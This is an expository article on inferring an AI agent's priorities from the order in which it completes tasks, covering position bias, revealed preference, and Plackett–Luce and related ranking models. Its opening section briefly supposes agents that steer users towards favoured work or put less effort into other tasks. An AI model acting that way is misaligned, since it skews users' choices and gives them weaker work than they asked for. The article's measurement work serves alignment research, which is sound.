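# Inferring an AI agent's priorities from the order in which it completes tasks

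## What the order of an agent's tasks could reveal

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to get something done for a user. People often give an agent several tasks at once. The sequence in which it completes them is its task order, which the agent has to choose unless someone fixes it beforehand. This order sometimes shows what the agent cares about. For example, it may write a report before answering an email because the report matters more to it. Often, though, the order has another explanation, such as the report's position in the list.

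*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which had twenty language models choose between tasks, gives practical reasons for wanting to know whether an agent has preferences. An agent that prefers some kinds of work may steer users towards them, or put less effort into the rest. When it acts on its own for long stretches, its preferences may clash with the user's, which makes them a concern for alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people intend. Unstable preferences would also be a weakness, because others could exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays ten cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. Wang and colleagues also point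 to AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, since preferences might be a basis for such interests.

The order of an agent's tasks can affect its results, because the work left until last may suffer. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that some models began to wrap up early as they neared the perceived limit of the text they could hold. The tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Opus 4.5.

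### How an agent works through a list

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a common version of this loop, known as ReAct. The program sends the model the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a call to a tool, such as a web search. If the model calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the record and sends the record back. This repeats until the model gives its final answer.

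If that record includes a to-do list, each pass through the loop can become a choice of task. *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (Newsham and Prince, 2025) provides a very clean example, in which models worked through 500 invented workdays. At every cycle, the model received the current time, the remaining tasks with their durations, and the tasks it had already completed. It had to return the identifier of the one task to do next. It could not skip any, and the run ended when no tasks were left.

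At each step, the agent chooses from the remaining set, which is the tasks it has not yet done. With four tasks, it chooses one of four, then one of three, then one of two, and the last task involves no choice. A completed list of n tasks therefore contains n−1 choices. The first choice is the most informative because it puts one task ahead of all the others, while the final choice puts one task ahead of only one other.

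Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, treat a survey respondent's ranking as a series of choices, the first from the whole set, the second from what is left, and so on. They stress that this is only an interpretation, since respondents need not fill in a ranking from best to worst. The agents in Newsham and Prince's experiment did choose in this sequence, but other agents may not. An agent can write out a complete plan at the start and then follow it, in which case it made all its choices at one moment and the later steps add little information.

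Task order is even harder to interpret in working products. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes a written to-do list on which each item moves from pending to in progress to completed, so an observer could read the order from the list. But the tools that keep this list are on by default only for models up to Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models work through multi-step jobs without a written list unless a developer asks for one. An agent can also run independent tool calls in parallel, so some steps have no order. Sometimes the surrounding program sets the order. For one agent in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the model writes down its tasks, then the software keeps the queue, removes the first item whenever a tool call succeeds, and stores rules about which steps must come before others. A log from such an agent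 partly reflects the programmer's rules.

### Four things people call a priority

"Priority" can mean more than one thing here, including what the user said is important. *First Things First* (2026) addresses this sense. A user's request mixes must-haves with nice-to-haves, and agents often try to satisfy every condition at once and return something that fails a hard requirement. An agent that does this has failed to follow the request, whatever it may or may not prefer.

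The order can also reflect urgency. An agent may answer a trivial email before writing an important report because the email needs a reply by noon and the report has no deadline. But agents don't always act on deadlines they know about. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that agents in timed negotiations did badly when they were told the time limit only once, yet the same model reached agreement when each turn included a short reminder to act with urgency. So an agent that leaves an urgent task until late may just have lost track of time.

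The order could also reveal what the agent is disposed to choose, meaning which task it tends to pick from a particular set in a particular kind of setting. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, so they avoid having to decide whether a model feels anything.

Unlike a disposition, a goal is an outcome the agent would pursue across situations, by different means as circumstances change. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she means to make a fire, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so her choice of wood alone does not show which she intends. An agent that always starts with the report has a disposition to do so, and it might also have the goal of pleasing whoever reads the report. Finding out would require changing the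 situation, for example by telling the agent that nobody will read it. *Social Priors* (2026) makes this kind of change by presenting the same piece of work as something a user needs, something a third party will use, something the model does for its own interest, or something no one will read.

Importance and urgency are facts about the request, so an observer can usually look them up, but has to infer the agent's dispositions and goals from its behaviour. The rest of the subject depends on how far task order is evidence for a disposition and how far it is evidence for a goal.

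### Why the report might come first

Suppose a user gives an agent four tasks: write a report, fix a bug, answer an email and tidy some files. The agent writes the report first. One of many possible explanations is that the report has a high priority weight. A task's priority weight is a positive number, inferred from the agent's behaviour, that governs how likely the agent is to pick that task next.

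The agent may have done the report first simply because it was at the top of the list. This tendency to choose an option because of its position, called position bias, can be a serious problem, so Wang and colleagues randomise which of two tasks comes first and estimate the bias separately. They found a large bias in several of their models. Shuffling the list can test for it. If the email gets done first whenever the user lists it first, the agent had no particular preference for the report.

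An agent might also order tasks by duration, doing long or short ones first regardless of their subject. It would be relying on its own estimates of how long each task will take, which can be far off. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which covers 68 tasks and four model families, found that models' advance estimates were four to seven times the real duration, often minutes for work that took seconds. An analyst who sorted the four tasks by their actual running times could therefore miss a duration rule that the agent was following.

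The tasks may also depend on each other. If the email asks for the report, the agent cannot answer it properly until the report exists, so the report will come first whatever the agent prefers. Such a precedence constraint leaves the agent fewer real options than the list suggests. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a step is eligible only if its prerequisites are complete and nobody has cancelled it. Agents had to track this in a record they wrote themselves, and a plain-text record was not enough for either of the open models tested. The tasks an agent is effectively choosing from may therefore differ from those an observer would list.

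Habit is harder to identify. It is a way of working that the agent applies to any list, such as finishing small tasks before starting a big one. *AgentHabit* (2026) characterises such working styles on everyday tasks, and includes system instructions (standing text that the model receives before the user's request) meant to produce particular styles. One instruction has the agent lay out the stages of a job and their dependencies, then order its actions by that plan. The line between a habit and a preference is blurry. An agent that always starts with a writing task could count as having either, and only changing the topic of the writing, or who requested it, would begin to distinguish them.

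Finally, the order may reflect an instruction, even one that doesn't mention order. When Newsham and Prince added a sentence asking GPT-4o to imagine being a conscientious person, it moved work tasks towards the front of the day. A standing rule can have a similar effect by accident. In one scenario from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a language learner tells an agent always to get confirmation before it adds a review session to the calendar. The agent could reasonably do other tasks while it waits for an answer, so adding the session would come late in the order for reasons unrelated to its appeal.

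Several of these explanations can be true together, and one run of the agent cannot separate them.

### Stated and revealed preference

An agent's stated preference is what it reports when asked, for example, which of the four tasks it would rather do, while its revealed preference is what an observer infers from its choices. The two diverge systematically in people, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they may in AI systems as well. They object that most earlier studies asked models for their preferences without attaching any consequences to the answers. In their forced-choice experiments, the model gets two options, names one on the first line of its reply, and then has to do it. *Social Priors* borrows this design, runs every pair in both orders, and reads the choice from the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B at the start of its reply. The first line is still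 a sort of statement, but it counts as a revealed preference because it determines which task the model does.

By this standard, the order in which an agent actually carries out its tasks is revealed behaviour. Newsham and Prince's experiment is a borderline case because the model replied only with a task identifier, and the clock then advanced by that task's listed duration.

Ordering tasks also differs from choosing between them, because an agent working through a to-do list eventually does every task, whereas a model given a forced choice avoids the one it turns down. The order can therefore show at most which task the agent would rather do sooner. This is not necessarily the task it likes more, since someone who hates tidying files may well do it first to be rid of it.

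The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson objected that even the most modern analysis of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", utility being the satisfaction that earlier economists assumed people maximise. He proposed to define preference by choice. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase shows that she prefers it, and nobody has to measure anything in her head. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that person better off. The method lasted, but economists mostly did not follow him in banishing mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson himself may later have changed his mind.

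Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind generally deny that machines have them, though they accept that a machine can behave as if it were choosing from a ranking. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, rejects both this view and the view that preferences are mere regularities in behaviour. He holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that very different mechanisms can produce them. This account fits AI agents rather well. An agent that expects a bug to take an hour to fix may leave it until last, but with a better estimate it might fix the bug earlier, even though what it is disposed to favour hasn't changed.

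### Why a hidden quantity needs a model

A priority weight is a latent quantity, which means that people can observe its effects but not the weight itself. A chess player's strength is another example. People infer it from wins and losses, but the weaker player sometimes wins, so they need a model, which is an assumption about how often a given gap in strength should lead to an upset.

Suppose the agent gets the same list of four tasks ten times and starts with the report in seven runs, the bug in two and the email in one. Some variation is normal, because language models usually produce text with some randomness. Turning these counts into a weight for each task requires a model of how a steady disposition and chance combine to produce a pick. Allison and Christakis use a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the option with the higher total ranks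 higher. One version of it leads to the Plackett–Luce model, the standard way to get priority weights from orders.

Any such model relies on assumptions that don't come from the counts. Allison and Christakis's version assumes that the relative preference between two items stays the same whatever else is available and whatever the respondent has already chosen. An agent that has just finished a long report might well turn to something easy next, which would violate this assumption. Allison and Christakis keep it as a reasonable approximation, partly because relaxing it leads to difficult computation or identification problems. They also note that violations are easier to detect in full rankings than in single choices.

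## Ranking models that turn orders into priority weights

### From one choice to a whole order

Allison and Christakis keep the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options. This is Luce's choice axiom, which the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Suppose an agent with the usual four tasks starts with the report in 40% of runs, the bug in 30%, the email in 20% and the files in 10%. The odds of the report over the bug are 4 to 3. If the user takes the email and the files off the list, the odds stay at 4 to 3 under the axiom, so the agent should start with the report in four runs out of seven.

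One positive number per task is therefore enough to fix the probability of every choice from every possible list. Let each task's weight w be the probability that the agent picks it from the full list. In a shorter list, the probabilities have to keep the same proportions as these weights, and they have to add up to one. Only one formula does both:

P(agent picks task i from set S) = wᵢ / (total weight of the tasks in S)

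This is Luce's choice rule. *ChoiceRank* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2017) uses it to estimate how often visitors to a web page click on each of its links. The available links change from page to page, much as an agent's remaining tasks change each time it completes one. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give the same probabilities as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The Plackett–Luce model applies Luce's rule again and again to whatever is left. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, compare it to drawing balls from a bag, where each remaining ball's chance of coming out next is its value divided by the total value still in the bag. If we number n tasks in the order the agent did them, the probability of that order is

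P(order) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

If the report has a weight of 4, the bug 3, the email 2 and the files 1, the agent picks the report first with probability 4/10. The remaining weights add up to 6, so it picks the bug next with probability 3/6, and then the email with probability 2/3, which leaves only the files. The order from heaviest to lightest therefore has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133. The reverse order has probability 1/10 × 2/9 × 3/7 = 0.0095, which makes it 14 times less likely.

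The most likely order is from heaviest to lightest, but an agent with these weights would produce it in only two runs out of fifteen. It would leave the report until last in about one run out of thirteen. A single surprising order is therefore weak evidence that the weights are wrong.

With only two tasks, the formula reduces to w₁/(w₁ + w₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In a longer list, the order of any subset of tasks follows the same formula with only that subset's weights. With the weights above, for example, the report comes before the bug in 4/7 of runs, wherever the two fall on the list. This property helps when records are incomplete. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) gives the probabilities for three common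 kinds of incomplete record: the first few items of a ranking, the full order of some subset, and a single choice from a subset. An analyst can therefore use a run that crashed after two tasks without guessing what the agent would have done next.

### The same model from random noise

The random utility model can lead to the same formula. In this model, each task has a fixed value u and random noise ε, and the agent does the tasks in descending order of u + ε. The probability of each order depends on the distribution of the noise. It matches Luce's rule if each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

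The proof is short if we turn the totals into waiting times. Let T = exp(−(u + ε)), so that the task with the highest total has the shortest wait. With Gumbel noise, the probability that T is longer than t works out as exp(−wt), where w = exp(u). Each task is then like an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, and a clock with twice the weight rings on average twice as soon. For task i to come first, its clock has to ring at some time t while all the others are still silent. Adding up the probability over every possible t gives

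∫ wᵢ exp(−wᵢt) × exp(−(sum of the other weights) × t) dt = wᵢ / (sum of all the weights)

This is Luce's rule again. Waiting times of this kind also have no memory, meaning that how long a clock has been silent doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to stay silent. After the first clock rings, the others behave as if they had just started, so the second task, and each one after it, follows Luce's rule among the tasks remaining. The whole order therefore has the Plackett–Luce probability, and each weight is the exponential of the task's fixed value. The report's weight is four times that of the files because its value is higher by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

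The two derivations describe different agents. In the noise version, the agent settles its whole order before it starts. In the bag version, it makes a new random choice after every task. For any given order, the two versions assign the same probability, so orders alone cannot distinguish them.

The value of 1.39 is in units of noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns training language models on human comparisons, lets the noise vary from prompt to prompt. In that setting, we can infer only the gap in value divided by the noise from choices between two options, so an agent with strong preferences and erratic behaviour could produce the same weights as one with mild preferences and steady behaviour.

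Other noise distributions give other models, such as the one the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which uses normally distributed noise. According to Allison and Christakis, it is harder to compute and typically gives very similar results. They also warn that the Plackett–Luce model is not reversible. An agent could fill its schedule from the back, repeatedly choosing which remaining task to leave until last. With the same odds between each pair as before, it would put the report last in 12% of runs, compared with about 8% for the agent that works from the front. An analyst fitting the model therefore has to decide which end the agent started from.

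### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Economists call Luce's axiom the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from the formula. The probability of picking the report from a set is the report's weight divided by the set's total weight, and the bug's probability is calculated the same way. When we divide one probability by the other, the total cancels, which leaves 4/3 whatever else the set contains.

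The property is most doubtful when two tasks are nearly the same. Suppose the list contains only the report and the bug, with weights of 4 and 3, so the agent starts with the bug in 3/7 of runs, or 43%. The user then adds a second, nearly identical report, also with a weight of 4. Under the formula, the agent now starts with the bug in 3/11 of runs, or 27%. But if the agent first chooses between writing and debugging, and then chooses which report to write, it should still start with the bug in 43% of runs.

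An agent like this has a single random inclination towards writing that raises or lowers both reports together, so the noise on the two is no longer independent. Allison and Christakis attribute the property mainly to independent noise and partly to the Gumbel distribution.

### Finding the weights that fit best

To estimate weights from a set of recorded orders, analysts usually look for the ones that make those orders most probable. For convenience they work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-likelihood. Each choice in the record contributes one term:

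log-likelihood = sum over all choices of [log(weight of the chosen task) − log(total weight of the remaining set)]

Maystre and Grossglauser note that this function is not concave in the weights, but becomes concave if we write each weight as exp(θ) and search over θ. A concave function has no local peaks below its maximum, so a program that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on one.

At the peak, the number of picks the model predicts for each task equals the actual number. If the agent picked the report over something else 40 times, the report's predicted probabilities, added up over every choice in which it was available, also come to 40. This suggests a simple procedure, which David Hunter analysed in 2004 as a minorisation–maximisation algorithm. The procedure starts with equal weights. For each choice in which a task was available, it divides 1 by the total weight of all the tasks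 then available, and it adds up the results. The task's new weight is the number of times the agent picked it divided by that sum. The procedure repeats with the new weights until they stop changing. The final pick in each run is excluded from all these counts and sums because the agent had no alternative.

For example, suppose an agent completes a report, a bug fix and an email in each of four runs. The order is report, bug, email in two runs, bug, report, email in another, and email, report, bug in the last. Leaving out the final task in each run, when the agent has no choice left, it picked the report four times, the bug three times and the email once. Starting from equal weights, the first round gives 0.55 for the report, 0.34 for the bug and 0.11 for the email, rescaled to add up to one. After further rounds, the weights settle at about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.09. Four runs are far too few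 to trust these figures, but the same calculation applies to larger samples.

Allison and Christakis pointed out that most survival-analysis software can fit this model, because its formula is identical to one that medical statisticians use to analyse which patients survive longest.

### When there are no finite weights

Without the fourth run, the email comes last every time. The agent never picks it over anything, so its estimated weight is zero, and its value u, the logarithm of the weight, is minus infinity. The ten runs from the earlier example have the same problem if we use only first choices. The agent never began with the files, so the files' estimated weight is also zero.

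*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives the exact condition for avoiding this problem. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. The condition goes back to Zermelo and to a 1957 proof by Lester Ford. The paper states it for contests between pairs, and in task orders one task beats another by coming before it.

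An agent that always repeats one order fails this test as badly as possible, because it never completes another task before the first one. Weights of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 give the repeated order a probability of 0.74. Weights of 1,000,000, 10,000, 100 and 1 raise it to 0.97, and wider gaps always raise it further, so there is no best set of weights. Agents will often repeat one order. If the developer turns off the randomness in a language model's output, the same list will tend to produce the same order every time, and more repetitions of that list will not help.

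The condition also fails if two groups of tasks never appear together. If an agent gets only writing tasks on some days and only coding tasks on others, its completion orders reveal the weights within each group but not how the groups compare. Even when tasks are well mixed, Bong and Rinaldo's analysis implies that the condition is more likely to fail when weights differ very widely, since the lowest-weight tasks are rarely completed before others.

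One remedy is to add a prior, an assumption about the weights made before seeing the data. Maystre and Grossglauser use a Gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive numbers, and prove that with a suitable setting there is always exactly one best set of finite weights. In effect, the prior adds a few imaginary wins to each task's record. If an agent always repeats one order, the data determine which task has the largest weight, but the prior largely determines how much larger it is. A claim such as "the report's weight is six times the email's" would then be misleading.

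### Adding features of the tasks

The rank-ordered logit makes a task's weight depend on the task's measured features. This helps explain why the agent favours the task and allows predictions for new tasks, which a separate weight for each task cannot do. Steven Beggs, Scott Cardell and Jerry Hausman introduced the model in 1981 to study demand for electric cars, using people's rankings of hypothetical vehicles. In the manual for the statistics program Stata, "rank-ordered logit", "exploded logit" and "Plackett–Luce model" are names for the same model.

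For an agent's tasks, it might look like this:

log(weight) = a × (1 if it is a writing task, otherwise 0) + b × (position in the list) + c × (expected duration)

The analyst estimates a, b and c by maximising the same log-likelihood. If b is −0.5, each step down the list multiplies a task's weight by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, so a task in fourth place has 22% of the weight it would have in first. If a is 0.7, a writing task has about twice the weight of a task of another kind with the same position and duration.

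The model includes position and duration as controls so that their effects aren't mistaken for a preference for writing. A control only works if it varies separately from the feature of interest. If the user always lists the report first, no calculation can separate the effect of its appeal from that of its position, which is why shuffling the list matters. Duration is harder to separate from the content of a task, since reports generally take longer than emails.

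Allison and Christakis show both uses of features in a survey of doctors. They asked 475 physicians to rank eight forms of life support by how likely they would be to withdraw each one, and 413 gave usable answers. The fitted odds of preferring to withdraw blood products over antibiotics were 2.69 to 1. They replaced the separate weights for each treatment with six features, such as expense and invasiveness, which a panel of specialists had scored. The doctors tended to prefer withdrawing treatments that were scarce, expensive or invasive, and those whose withdrawal led to a quick death. Male and female doctors also seemed to have different preferences, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for age. An agent's apparent preference for one kind of task could similarly weaken once the model accounts for task duration.

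The number of tasks limits how many features an analyst can use. Eight treatments have only seven independent differences between them, so a model with seven features that stay fixed for each treatment would fit as well as one with a separate weight for each treatment. Four tasks allow only three such features. To learn whether an agent favours writing, urgency, brevity or some combination, the analyst has to give it many different tasks. List position doesn't count towards this limit if it changes from run to run, because it then varies even for the same task.

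### Whether later choices are noisier

The model treats every choice in an order as equally careful, but people who rank a long list may think hard about their favourites and hurry through the rest. In 1982, Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin found that the estimated effects of features changed as they included more of the lower ranks. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the effects often shrank steadily towards zero, as they would if people's choices became more random further down the list.

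An agent could show the same pattern because its record of past actions gets longer as it works, or because it cares about the order of the first few tasks but not about what happens to the rest.

Hausman and Ruud addressed this by multiplying all the effects by a separate scale factor at each rank. The factor is 1 for the first choice, so a factor of 0.5 for the third would mean that features have half as much influence on that choice. A more general test lets every effect differ at every rank, then checks whether the fit improves more than it would by chance. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) similarly fits separate effects for each of the first few ranks in families' rankings of schools.

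Allison and Christakis used a simpler version on their doctors, splitting the eight ranks into an early half and a late half. The two halves differed clearly, with a chi-square statistic of 74.3 on 7 degrees of freedom, where chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 14. A better explanation than noise is that antibiotics, the baseline treatment, ranked differently in the later choices. Noise was probably not the reason, because more random choices should have pulled the treatments' values closer together, and their spread barely fell, from 0.810 to 0.767. They add that differences between individual doctors can also produce this kind of result, even if no doctor's judgement changes along the way.

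A simulation gives a stronger reason for caution. In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) simulated people who each had one fixed total for each of three options and ranked the options by it, so their second choices were no more careless than their first. When the noise in these totals was Gumbel, the standard test wrongly found inconsistency about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate. When the noise was uniform or normal, it did so in about 20% of samples of 100 people, 55% of samples of 300 and 78% of samples of 500. The scale factor for the second choice averaged below 0.7, as though people had become much less careful.

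Yan and Yoo conclude that the test detects violations of the independence assumption better than it detects careless ranking. If an agent's scale factor drops at later steps, the agent may be becoming erratic, its preferences may be changing as it works, or it may only be that its noise does not follow a Gumbel distribution.

If the later ranks look unreliable, the analyst can drop them by treating all tasks after, say, the third as tied. This loses information, but sometimes the conclusions stay the same. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people rank four language models after talking to them, and reached the same conclusions from the top choices alone as from the full rankings.

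### Agents with several modes

Weights describe an average over runs, so they can hide large differences between individual rankings. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o rank the four models while role-playing each participant. The Plackett–Luce weights from the human and simulated rankings had a correlation of at least 0.98, though over only four models. The individual rankings agreed much less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the simulations scored at most 0.22, while people's rankings scored 0.57 against their own numerical ratings.

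An agent's priorities might also differ between runs. Suppose that in half its runs it favours substantial work, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the report, bug, email and files. In the other half it favours small jobs, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each task then comes first in a quarter of all runs, so the agent looks indifferent from its first choices alone, but its later choices show that it isn't. After starting with the report, it turns to the bug 44% of the time, compared with 33% for an indifferent agent, because a run that starts with the report is probably one that favours substantial work.

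A mixture model represents this behaviour with several sets of weights and a probability for each. Analysts have to estimate all of these at once, usually without knowing which mode produced which run. This may be impossible even with unlimited data, because the model may not be identifiable, meaning that different parameter values can produce the same pattern of data. With two tasks, for example, analysts can learn only how often the report comes first, and countless pairs of modes would produce the same frequency.

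Zhao and colleagues proved that a mixture of k modes is not identifiable from complete orders of 2k − 1 or fewer tasks. Two modes therefore need at least four tasks, and three need at least six. They also proved that four tasks are enough for two modes. A weaker property they proved, generic identifiability, allows exceptions only for a vanishingly small share of possible parameter values. It holds for up to two modes with six tasks and up to six modes with eight.

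Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy fitted four modes to votes from an Irish election with five candidates, and interpreted the modes as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues later pointed out that five candidates are too few for four modes, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well. Someone who reports that an agent has a "deadline mode" and a "tidying mode" should check whether a different set of modes would explain its task orders equally well.

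Incomplete records make the problem worse. Zhao and Xia's results imply that two modes cannot be identified from the first two tasks of each run, or from separate choices between pairs. If the list has at least four tasks, the first three tasks of each run are enough, as are single choices from sets of two, three and four. An experiment that only offers an agent two tasks at a time, and treats each choice separately, therefore cannot recover two modes, no matter how many times it is run. If the modes depend on something observable, such as the system instructions, fitting each condition separately is much easier.

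### Strict priorities instead of weights

Weights imply that priorities can be traded off against each other. If urgency and importance both add to a task's value, a sufficiently important task will usually beat one that is slightly more urgent. An agent could instead have lexicographic priorities. For example, it might sort tasks by deadline and consider importance only to break ties, so that no amount of importance makes up for a later deadline.

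An analyst who fits a rank-ordered logit to such an agent will see the estimated effect of deadlines grow without limit, for the same reason that a repeated order gives infinite weights. This is a warning sign, but a large effect could also come from ordinary weights if the tasks in the data did not differ much in importance. The analyst can test this by offering the agent tasks that differ more, such as a trivial one due at noon and an extremely important one due at 12:05, and checking whether it ever starts with the important one.

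Lexicographic priorities with some tolerance can produce behaviour that no set of weights allows. Suppose an agent picks the task with the earlier deadline, but treats deadlines less than an hour apart as equal and then picks the more important task. Task A is due at 9:00, B at 9:40 and C at 10:20, and C is the most important and A the least. The agent picks B over A and C over B, because the deadlines in each pair are only 40 minutes apart and the later task is more important. But it picks A over C, because A is due 80 minutes earlier. These preferences form a cycle, which weights can't produce. Each task's weight is a single number, so if C's is larger than B's and B's is larger than A's, C's must be larger than A's.

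Real agents may follow strict rules about a few things, such as always doing security fixes first, and make trade-offs among everything else. An analyst could fit weights separately to the tasks within each priority level.

### Language models and random utility

The random utility model only approximates what happens in a person's brain, but part of it is exactly true of language models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a setting called the temperature, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws a token at random with these probabilities.

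*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this procedure is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise, where the scores are the fixed values and the temperature is the scale of the noise. The proof uses the same integral as the alarm clock example above. If an agent names its next task with a single token, its choice follows Luce's rule, with a weight of exp(score/temperature) for each task. With an open model, an observer can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from choices.

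One reason not to read too much into these weights is that the developer can change them by changing the temperature, without changing the language model. If the report's score is 1 higher than the bug's, the odds in the report's favour are 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 to 1 at 0.5.

A more basic problem is that any set of positive probabilities also has this form. A loaded die is a random utility model if we take the logarithm of each face's probability as its value, even though a die has no preferences. When a language model completes "The capital of France is", the high score for "Paris" reflects what usually comes next in text. The equivalence applies to this case as well as to a choice between tasks, so it cannot show that the scores are preferences.

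The language model's token scores would look like preferences if they were stable from one situation to another, but they depend on the whole prompt. Within one prompt, softmax fixes the odds between two tokens, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives holds automatically. But after every task the agent gets a new prompt, with a shorter list and a longer history, and the model computes new scores. The Plackett–Luce model needs the report's weight to stay the same relative to the bug's at every step, and the language model's architecture does not guarantee this.

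Buchanan and Foster call their conditions for stable preferences "not mechanical consequences of the architecture", and test them on twelve models choosing between investment portfolios. The models nearly always ranked portfolios consistently, but many favoured one label when the two options were identical, and adding a plainly worse third option shifted the odds between the other two. They also trained a small open model towards two chosen attitudes to risk, and their method recovered both accurately from new choices. So the method can find stable values if they exist, at least in this narrow setting.

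Agents usually write out some reasoning before they choose. The softmax result then applies to each token of the reasoning, and the final choice depends on which reasoning the model happened to produce. The model might focus on the deadline in one run and on how quick the email would be in another. Across many runs, the agent's choices average over these lines of reasoning, so they behave more like a mixture with many modes than like a single set of weights. Buchanan and Foster limited their experiments to one-token answers and leave open whether the preferences they measured persist with longer reasoning.

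## What an order cannot identify, even in theory

More runs make an estimate of an agent's weights more precise, but even infinitely many runs would not answer some questions about its priorities. Very different motives can produce the same weights, so an analyst who knew the weights exactly might still not know why the agent does the report first.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose an analyst fits a rank-ordered logit to each of two agents' task orders, using each task's importance to the user, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its duration in hours. The coefficients on importance and duration are 2 and −1 for agent A, and 1 and −0.5 for agent B. Each agent's coefficients are scaled relative to the noise in its choices, so A's may be twice as large only because A chooses less erratically, not because it cares more about importance.

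Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, faced this problem when they estimated how language models weigh different errors in medical diagnosis. Multiplying all the weights and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the scale of the weights from the noise. They therefore fix the noise at 1 and interpret only ratios, such as the weight on missing an illness relative to the weight on a false alarm. Agents A and B have the same ratio, since for both of them one extra point of importance makes up for two extra hours of work.

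Ratios between priority weights are less safe to interpret than ratios between coefficients, because they change with the noise in the agent's choices. If an agent names its next task with a single token, halving the sampling temperature squares every weight, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1.

An agent that never errs would reveal less about its priorities than one that sometimes does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for comparisons between courses of action in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the agent errs at the rates the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, those rates show how far apart the options are in value, whereas error-free choices show only which option is better. They warn that the result depends very heavily on the precise form of the noise in the agent's choices. An estimate of how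 much more an agent favours one task than another therefore depends partly on the noise the analyst assumed.

### Importance divided by duration

Task order also mixes how much a task matters with how long it takes. Suppose each task has an importance, measured as the cost of every hour that passes before the task is done, and the agent wants to minimise the total:

total cost = sum over all tasks of (importance × time at which the task finishes)

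W. E. Smith showed in 1956 that the sum of each task's importance multiplied by its finishing time is smallest when tasks run in descending order of importance divided by duration. Suppose a report has an importance of 10 and takes 5 hours, while an email has an importance of 1 and takes 0.1 hours. If the email goes first, it finishes at 0.1 hours and the report at 5.1, so the total is 1 × 0.1 + 10 × 5.1 = 51.1. If the report goes first, the total is 10 × 5 + 1 × 5.1 = 55.1. An agent minimizing this total should therefore answer the email first, even though the report is ten times as important. An observer who assumed that the most important task comes first would wrongly conclude that the email matters more to the agent.

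The proof in Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), *Elements of Scheduling*, swaps neighbouring tasks, which doesn't affect when any other task finishes. Putting the email first delays the report by 0.1 hours, which adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the total. Putting the report first delays the email by 5 hours, which adds 1 × 5 = 5, so the two totals differ by 4. In any neighbouring pair, the task with the higher ratio of importance to duration should go first, so an order that no swap can improve must be sorted by that ratio.

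In this example, the email stays first until the report's importance exceeds 50. Even an analyst who knew both durations and that the agent followed Smith's rule could conclude only that the report was at most 50 times as important as the email. If every task is equally important, the rule becomes "shortest first", so an agent that cared equally about all four tasks might do the email, the files, the bug and the report, in that order. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to slightly noisy versions of this order would give the email the largest priority weight.

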